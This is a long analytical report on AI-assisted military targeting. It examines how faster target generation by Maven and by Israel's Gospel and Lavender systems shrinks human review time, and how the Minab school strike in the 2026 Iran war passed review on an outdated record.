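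The Pentagon could run a better test by using its own records to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, in the same region and against similar targets. It would also need to investigate both groups equally thoroughly. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

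## How does the pace of targeting cut the time for review?

When software nominates more targets, more wrong nominations can get through even if its accuracy improves. A faster pace may also lower the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, because they have less time for each one. That time depends on how many targets an armed force handles in a day and how many reviewers it has.

### How many targets a day?

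The best-known staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison covers efficiency but not how many wrong targets each cell approved. The exercises also used practice targets, so reviewers did not face real uncertainty about who was inside a building.

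In a real operation, the corps' targeting team processed far fewer targets, 55 a day, according to *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Officials told GAO they believed AI tools could raise this to 5,000. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said better ways of sharing and processing data had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours.

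The figure of 5,000 also appears in Manson's book on Project Maven. The Verge reports that an official told Manson the technology had increased the number of targets the United States hit each day from under 100 to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with large language models.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests US forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven. The lower baseline of under 100 may refer to something narrower, such as targets that staff find and strike on the same day.

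The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits a CSIS estimate, quoted by Pigman (2026) in *AI at war*, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. These figures are far below 5,000, which remains a claim about what the system could do. They also don't show how much of the pace was due to software. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A force with enough aircraft and missiles in place can strike a long list of targets quickly.

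### Minutes per target

A hypothetical headquarters illustrates what these rates could mean for reviewers. If 20 reviewers each spend a full 12-hour shift every day reviewing targets, together they have 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Time per target if one person reviews it | Time each if three people review it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 340 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
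| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5,000 | Under 3 minutes | Under 1 minute |

The last column is probably more realistic, since an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all have to look at the same target. But the work won't divide evenly among them. If only two of the 20 reviewers are lawyers and every target needs a legal opinion, the lawyers have less than a minute and a half for each opinion at 1,000 targets a day, and adding analysts would not give them more time. At 5,000, they have 17 seconds, slightly less than the 20 seconds reported for some approvals in Gaza.

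A shorter review also changes which errors people can catch. With more than two hours, a reviewer can read the original reports, find a translator or ask for a drone to watch the street. In 14 minutes, they could perhaps compare the image with an older one and open a report or two. In three minutes, they can check little more than the image and the machine's summary. That may be enough to catch a wrong label, but probably not an out-of-date record, so a faster pace is likely to weaken the checks that bring in outside evidence the most.

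Probasco reports that some US Army leaders hope to go even faster and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour on the battlefield. A cell of 20 people who split these decisions among themselves would have 72 seconds for each one, and a commander who made them all alone would have 3.6 seconds. The goal counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one, and some dismissals are quick. Even so, no commander could weigh evidence at that rate, so they would have to approve targets in batches or rely on other people's checks.

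### Why strikes per day are not reviews per day

Staff can review a target long before anyone strikes it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners lock the target list 36 hours before the mission in the three-day cycle for planned air strikes. Planners must therefore have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war with Iran began. If the 20 reviewers in the illustration had spent 100 days on 1,000 targets, they would have had 24 hours of working time for each target instead of 14 minutes.

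Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The software may have found new targets that day or re-ranked a list that staff had already built. The difference matters for review because staff could have checked targets on an existing list earlier. Preparing a target early is also risky, because a building's use can change after the last check.

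The opening day may therefore be a poor guide to how rushed reviewers were. As the war went on, more of the targets were probably new. Klare reports that after US forces attack a target, the system can go through the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. At 300 to 500 targets a day, the 20 reviewers would have 29 to 48 minutes for each. But the published strike totals don't include the number of reviewers, so nobody can calculate the actual review time from them.

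Strike totals can also understate the amount of reviewing, because they leave out the nominations that reviewers rejected. If reviewers had to look at two nominations for each strike, the average time per nomination would be half the time per strike.

Claims about targeting in "seconds" are just as hard to turn into review times. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But according to the same statement, synchronising targeting across Central Command's region takes hours, down from weeks, so the seconds probably refer to single steps, such as gathering data. In 2024, a general told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that a "target pass", which sends a target's details to another unit, now took under a minute. Units can send these details faster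 without anyone having to check them faster.

Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, rejects the idea that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he points to the separate roles of analysts, lawyers and commanders. But all of them could take part and still have too little time for their reviews.

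### Why armed forces want speed

Some targets leave little time for review. Fecteau recalls that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could strike them. People may die if reviewing such a launcher takes too long.

Most buildings don't pose this problem. The White House's count for Iran includes 1,450 targets in the country's industrial base, and a factory can usually be struck a day later. Commanders may still want to hit many fixed sites quickly. According to Klare, US officials value Maven's speed partly because it helps them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. That is a reason to keep the whole campaign moving fast, but a commander could often postpone a strike on one doubtful factory and hit another target first.

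Fear of a faster enemy also pushes armed forces to hurry. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary when Maven began, wanted automation to let the United States get ahead of an adversary's thinking. Pentagon officials told Manson that war would eventually move faster than humans can think. Manson had in mind a war between the United States and China in which both sides used AI. If each side expects the other to cut human review, each has a reason to do so first. Habits formed for such a war could also carry over to a war against a slower opponent, in which there is less to gain from hurrying.

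Armed forces may reward volume because it is easy to count. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, criticises an "excessive focus" on how many targets US forces have struck. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Early in a statement to Congress, Stanley cites the 13,000 targets as evidence of what the software had achieved. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who led the XVIII Airborne Corps during Maven's development, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting.

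An officer who holds back a doubtful target for an hour lowers a count that superiors see the next morning, and no count records a wrongful strike that the delay prevented. If superiors judge staff by a goal such as 1,000 decisions an hour, staff may treat it as a quota, even though it isn't one.

Labour-saving software makes it tempting to cut staff. Stanley told Congress that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", and presented the ability to expand operations without adding people as a fundamental shift. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count lower staffing needs among the benefits of using AI to plan air strikes, but warn that capable software may lead leaders to underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still requires. A headquarters that has lost its spare reviewers can't easily replace them when the pace rises or the software fails.

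Kane and Chaudhry describe a similar gap in testing. In May 2026, the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in staff and facilities for evaluating their models. The Pentagon's AI strategy also calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. Reviewers may therefore have to work quickly with software before anyone has had time to find its typical mistakes.

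### The case that automation frees time for judgement

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, argues that the old way of working left little time to think. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said people had spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Stanley describes analysts who typically watched drone video for 16 hours a day. Manson cites five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot.

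If software collects the evidence, people could spend far more time examining it. They may also learn more in each minute, so a short review with good records can be better than a long one without them. In Afghanistan, according to Lawfare, Palantir's earlier software combined records from different sources and showed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. An officer planning another raid would want to know that, and might not have found it in a week of searching separate files.

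Cukor's percentages also imply a limit to how much time automation can free. Suppose 100 people work 12-hour days on 100 targets and spend 3 per cent of their time on analysis. If software then takes over all the data collection, they can analyse targets all day.

| | Staff | Targets a day | Analysis time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 100 | 22 minutes |
| With it, same workload | 100 | 100 | 12 hours |
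| Ten times the targets | 100 | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| Fifty times the targets | 100 | 5,000 | 14 minutes |
| Ten times the targets, a fifth of the staff | 20 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |

Raising the share of time spent on analysis from 3 to 100 per cent multiplies that time by about 33. Each target therefore gets more analysis than before as long as the number of targets per person rises less than 33-fold. Cukor's argument holds easily if the same staff handle ten times as many targets. If they handle 50 times as many, or if a fifth of the staff handle ten times as many, each target gets less attention than before.

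The Scarlet Dragon comparison exceeds the limit. If 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 people could do at most a third as much analysis for the same output. This is only a rough check, because Cukor was not describing that cell and many of its 2,000 people may have had jobs that involved no analysis. But it shows that the most extreme claims about saving labour and about gaining time for judgement can't both be true.

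Time spent collecting data can be useful, because someone who opens a report to copy out coordinates may notice that the report is three years old.

### More scrutiny or more targets?

How a force uses the saved time depends partly on what limits the number of strikes. If it is short of aircraft or ammunition, it can review targets for longer without striking fewer of them. If it has weapons ready and needs only approval, every extra minute of review appears to delay a strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly, and propose using AI to speed up resupply as well. As armed forces remove such delays, human review may become the slowest remaining step, and so the obvious one to cut.

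Commanders can prevent this by setting aside time for human review. In the air-planning system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose, software would assign aircraft to targets in minutes, a job that now takes 12 to 18 hours. Their plan would still allow a few hours for people to review and revise the result. But the software would also make it easier to add targets after the list is locked, and people would have the least time to check those.

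The time left for review also depends on how many targets are worth striking. A force that works faster through a fixed list finishes earlier or checks more carefully, but if the list has no fixed end, it can use all of the saved time to find more targets. By July 2026, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor. A force in that position could have its reviewers recheck the remaining targets. If its leaders still wanted a high daily count, it might instead accept weaker candidates, which would raise the share of nominations that are wrong.

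Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he did not say how many minutes they have. He was also a witness at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held in Washington on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses there told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

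Human Rights Watch (2026) called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would remove the pressure the software puts on reviewers, but it could force analysts to collect data by hand again.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, defends the use of AI in targeting. He told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence from detection to strike and AI that controls it. But software that only supports people can still set their pace. If it queues targets faster than they can check them, a commander may formally control every strike but have three minutes to think about each. Fecteau, who also defends the current process, worries that the software's recommendations will encourage reviewers to accept them without scrutiny.

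Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, is less concerned about the minutes before a strike than about nobody checking the result afterwards, which he considers the biggest risk. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

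If Lewis is right, some of the time that software saves should go to investigating past strikes. In the illustration with 100 staff and 1,000 targets a day, a tenth of staff time would be 120 hours a day, enough for ten full investigations of 12 hours each. After a month, the headquarters would have 300 cases from which to estimate how often its reviewers had approved a wrong target.

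## What is known about review times and approval rates in Gaza?

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person software had marked for attack in Gaza. This is one officer's account, and it covers a single check, not the whole review of a strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has not published review times or an approval rate, so outsiders rely on anonymous officers, the army's replies and a few leaked numbers.

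### What Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures to attack. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the army's "target bank", a list of places and people it may strike later. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day, which is about 700 times as many.

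In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reports that the Lavender software rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learns what known members have in common and looks for others who resemble them. According to the Post, someone's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address and phone number. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

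Where's Daddy tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have gone home, so that the air force can bomb the house. Its errors are about where someone is and when, because it doesn't assess whether the person is a militant.

Better machine perception would help Gospel more than Lavender. Gospel searches images for physical objects, much as Maven does. Lavender estimates whether someone belongs to an armed group, which even a perfect image would seldom show.

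### Twenty seconds, 10 per cent and 37,000 people

Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated human targets. They could describe their own orders and work, and what colleagues told them, but they could not know the average review time across the army.

The 20-second figure comes from one of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. In that time, B. checked that the person was a man, which could be done by listening to a recording of the person's voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. B. did dozens of these checks a day and felt they added nothing except "a stamp of approval". After this check, the expected civilian harm still had to be examined before a strike.

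A check like this can catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a militant. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, including 8 men and 2 women who are not militants. The reviewer rejects the 2 women and approves everyone else, so the approval rate is 98 per cent but the check catches only 20 per cent of the errors. The 8 men are approved however carefully the reviewer listens. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of those.

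The 10 per cent error rate comes from a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender, which intelligence staff checked about two weeks into the war. They found that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of the sample to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. Sampling error would be small, about three percentage points either way for a sample of 300.

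It is less clear what the testers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. If the testers used the same loose definition of a militant, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were civilians.

The error rate also depends on the score that officers required. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. In a hypothetical case where 10 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were misidentified, and 30 per cent of the next 17,000, about 19 per cent of the whole list would be misidentified. An error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a lower one.

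Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number kept changing with the threshold. At a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 of those people would be wrongly listed, but the army did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful killings. The IDF denies that a kill list existed.

The officers' accounts also conflict about timing. The army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza, the army began to track everyone Lavender had marked. Few people may have died after a 20-second check if E. is right, but the practice could have gone on for weeks and affected thousands if the other source is.

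### What the later checks could catch

B.'s approval was subject to an examination of civilian harm, so a careful reviewer at that stage could still have stopped a strike. But the examination was often crude. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes a model that 17 soldiers and officials said intelligence officers routinely used. The model estimated from phone signals what share of a neighbourhood's residents had stayed, and assumed that the same share of each building's pre-war residents were still inside.

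The model could not account for people who had moved in. In November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have estimated well below 16 occupants. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 of them died. A reviewer could not have found this undercount by checking the arithmetic.

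A soldier told the Post that software showed a green light when a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, low enough to send it to a commander for a decision. A block that had housed 100 people could therefore get a green light with 25 still inside. The estimate did not count switched-off phones or children without phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

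According to Abraham's sources, officers approving strikes on junior militants applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths rather than weighing the harm in each case. One source put the limit at 15 civilians for each militant, and another put it at 20. Kingsley reports that an order of 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. A reviewer who applied such a limit correctly would approve strikes that killed many people, and the catch rate would not reflect those strikes because the nominated person might really have been a militant.

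A correct nomination could also go out of date before the strike. One of Abraham's sources recalled a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building. A longer review of the man's file at 8 p.m. would not have helped them, but a second check shortly before the strike might have.

### The army's reply and the other investigations

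In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives the army could attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a fuller statement, first published that June, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must independently examine whether a suggestion is valid, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also said that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for identifying a target.

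Other evidence partly supports the army's description of Lavender as a "database". Kingsley cites 16 soldiers and officials who said that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. But three people told the Post that Lavender scored individuals. Abraham also quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and setting a threshold for attack. A database can hold scores, so much of this dispute is about what to call the system. The army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with those accounts.

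The human check depends more on whether reviewers treated an entry in Lavender as sufficient proof. The other two investigations found that this varied.

More than a dozen people familiar with the systems told the Post about a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock and vetting a suggestion took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war, the army reduced this to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times it was enough that the target was male.

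Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said a listing in Lavender was enough in other units. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

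| Account | Who gave it | Reported check on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham | Six intelligence officers | About 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male, according to one of them |
| Washington Post | More than a dozen people | Three minutes to five hours, but sometimes only "male" or no corroboration |
| Kingsley | More than 100 soldiers and officials | From overhearing an admission to finding a name in Lavender |
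| IDF | Official statements | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |

The three investigations may not be fully independent, because nearly all the sources are anonymous and the same officer could have spoken to more than one newspaper. Still, all three report that some units did very little checking. The IDF's description of what its rules require doesn't show how often people followed them.

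In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn and two colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They cite only the Post's investigation. Its range of three minutes to five hours is good evidence that 20 seconds was not the usual review time. But the Post also describes approvals with no corroboration or only a check of sex, which is what B. described. Most likely, some units reviewed some junior targets in seconds, and many other reviews took far longer.

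Their point about commanders is stronger, and B.'s account supports it. Commanders learned that about one in ten listings was wrong, accepted that error rate, and reduced the checks. The reviews may have been short because of the confidence levels that Kahn and her colleagues describe.

### Complacent reviewers or orders not to look?

Bainbridge's argument would explain the short reviews as the result of reviewers losing attention because the machine was usually right. The reviewers might also have been too busy to look harder, or their superiors might have told them they didn't need to.

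B. seems to have had time for longer checks, at least if the checks themselves were the only burden. A hundred checks at 20 seconds each would take 33 minutes. For the army as a whole, five minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 3,100 hours, less than one day's work for 300 soldiers on 12-hour shifts. Half an hour on each person would take the same soldiers about five days. Those soldiers had other work, and few may have known enough Arabic to judge an intercepted call. But these totals suggest that the army could have made time for longer checks if it had prioritized them.

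One of Abraham's sources defended spending officers' time on senior commanders but not on junior militants, even at the risk of attacking someone by mistake. There was also pressure to produce more targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for them, and five officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a set number a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. According to that account, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. He was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

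Most of this evidence suggests that the short checks resulted from policy. B. knew about the 10 per cent error rate, so misplaced faith in the machine cannot explain the short check. Several people could describe the steps by which the army relaxed its requirements. It went from requiring two pieces of human intelligence to requiring one, and for some targets it came to accept a male voice as enough.

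The orders left B. nothing to judge except the person's sex, so following them was not automation bias. An alert reviewer who distrusted all software would have approved the same wrongly listed men under the same rule. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore have made little difference, but restoring the requirement for two human sources could have made a large one. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, since their established practice was to default to the automated settings.

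Commanders could still have been complacent. B. said the protocol shrank to a few seconds after officers realised that Lavender was right most of the time, so a good record did lead to less checking, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. The change came from an order rather than wandering attention. Whether it was complacency depends on the value of the lives at risk, which a commander can misjudge even when he knows the exact error rate.

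Some individual bias is also likely, because units differed and junior officers had considerable discretion. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, but this trust doesn't show that anyone ignored contrary evidence. An investigator looking for automation bias would need cases in which reviewers were allowed to look further and had access to evidence against the nomination, but approved it anyway. The published accounts mostly describe what officers required of one another.

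Former officials told the Post that the intelligence reports senior commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. Commanders therefore often couldn't adjust their trust in the software. If they didn't know that a machine had produced a claim, they also couldn't have deferred to it because it came from a machine.

### The missing records

If the army's systems record when an analyst opens a nomination, which reports the analyst reads and when the analyst decides, those logs would show how common 20-second reviews were. Counts of rejected nominations by unit and week would show whether checking fell sharply after the army approved Lavender's lists. The counts could also be used to test the IDF's claim that superiors overruled analysts who relied on Lavender alone, since those reversals should appear in them. Approval rates alone would not show what share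 of mistaken nominations analysts caught.

The army may not have the evidence to calculate a catch rate. After earlier assassinations in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked whether the target had died and how many civilians had died too, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for the junior militants whom AI had marked, and learned only whether the building had blown up. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was no such process, the 10 per cent figure from the second week of the war may be the only measurement anyone made of Lavender's errors.

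+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified list, leaked in 2025, on which the army had recorded 7,330 operatives as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead as of May that year. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* compares those 8,900 with at least 53,000 total deaths, so identified fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead.

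This does not mean that 83 per cent of nominations were wrong. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five relatives or neighbours, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians even though every nomination was correct. Some of the dead may also have been fighters whom the army never identified.

The leaked list could still help an auditor. It names 47,653 people as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad and is based on documents that the army seized in Gaza, so it seems to draw on evidence other than phone patterns. An auditor with access to both lists could count how many of the people Lavender marked are not on the leaked list. Being on or off that list would not prove that someone was a fighter or a civilian, but a large mismatch would be a reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure.

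In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigations, so some of these people may have spoken to reporters before. In *‘NAZA’*, the directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, a claim more about policy than about inattentive analysts. Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026) reports that the IDF called the film's account of its targeting "distorted, misleading and disingenuous". In October the IDF updated its statement on Gospel and Lavender, repeating that a person examines every target but giving no review times and no count of the nominations that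 analysts rejected.

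## What did the Minab school strike show about human review?

Outsiders have not seen the Israeli army's logs, which might show how carefully its reviewers checked each target. Officials have told reporters much more about how one wrong target passed review in the US war with Iran, though most spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not published its own investigation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed it as a military site.

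### The strike and the death toll

The school was closing early because the war had begun, and parents were on their way to collect their children. Many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice, according to Airwars (2026). A teacher who survived recalled a second missile less than a minute after the first.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final total of 156, down from an earlier 168. The final total included 120 students, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at at least 175. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 people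 in total. That figure may count some adults twice, because 168 had earlier been the total for everyone. The counts by Airwars and the prosecutor are probably the most reliable, because they nearly agree and rest largely on named victims.

### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite images show the site changing over several years. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base, the Times found. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding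 buildings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This change gave analysts another reason to re-examine the site.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

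The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Minab was therefore one case of a problem officials had known about for years.

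The age of the imagery may have mattered less than it first seems. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, and a sharp enough image from that year should have shown the pitch and the playground. A reviewer could have caught the error even with those pictures, but only by checking whether they still matched the label.

### The checks before the strike

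The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the target database, passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target. Officers there used the agency's data to create the coordinates. The Times reports that these officers are responsible for checking what they receive, and that intelligence officers are expected to update older records with newer imagery. But the DIA had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, and the Minab base was naval.

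Vetting the intelligence on a target for accuracy is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting.

Reviewers would normally have taken another look in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who explain that a reviewer who saw something odd could have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did. Under this procedure, reviewers get the comparison, which would be the best evidence of a problem, only if they already suspect one.

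The databases also contained warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", Common Dreams recounts. Two of the three said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives more of CNN's findings in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). Both MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the ones that most threatened US forces, such as missile launch sites and aircraft. When the war began, they had not yet updated many lower-priority targets, including the school. CNN also found an image from December 2025 in which many people seemed to be playing in the schoolyard, so an update could well have exposed the error.

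Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked about the building, but none of them reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. Bloomberg's sources said that their teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the Pentagon, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

### How the official account changed

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was probably a common kind of human mistake in war. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

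Torpey reports that by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were giving Bloomberg a longer list of causes: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on the Maven Smart System. Some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Staff put the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The pace of the opening attack also left less time to confirm targets.

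These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March, officials were mainly explaining where the error came from, and none of the later reports blames AI for the incorrect record. The September finding is about why nobody caught the error afterwards. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If that accurately describes Maven's role, some users were relying on a check that did not exist, which supports the investigators' point.

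Without the full report, it is hard to know how much weight the investigators gave to each cause. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July. A US official told Cohen that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. There was still no sign of its release in early December.

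Because of the secrecy, reviewers may also have spent months approving targets without learning how the Minab target passed review. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the in-depth intelligence review that the agency usually conducts after a notable strike. A US official said the investigation was intended to replace that review.

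### Would better perception have caught the error?

A more accurate object detector would probably have made no difference, because the error was in the site's stored status. A perfect detector would have found no launcher in the yard, but many military buildings have none outside, so its absence would not have shown that the stored status was wrong.

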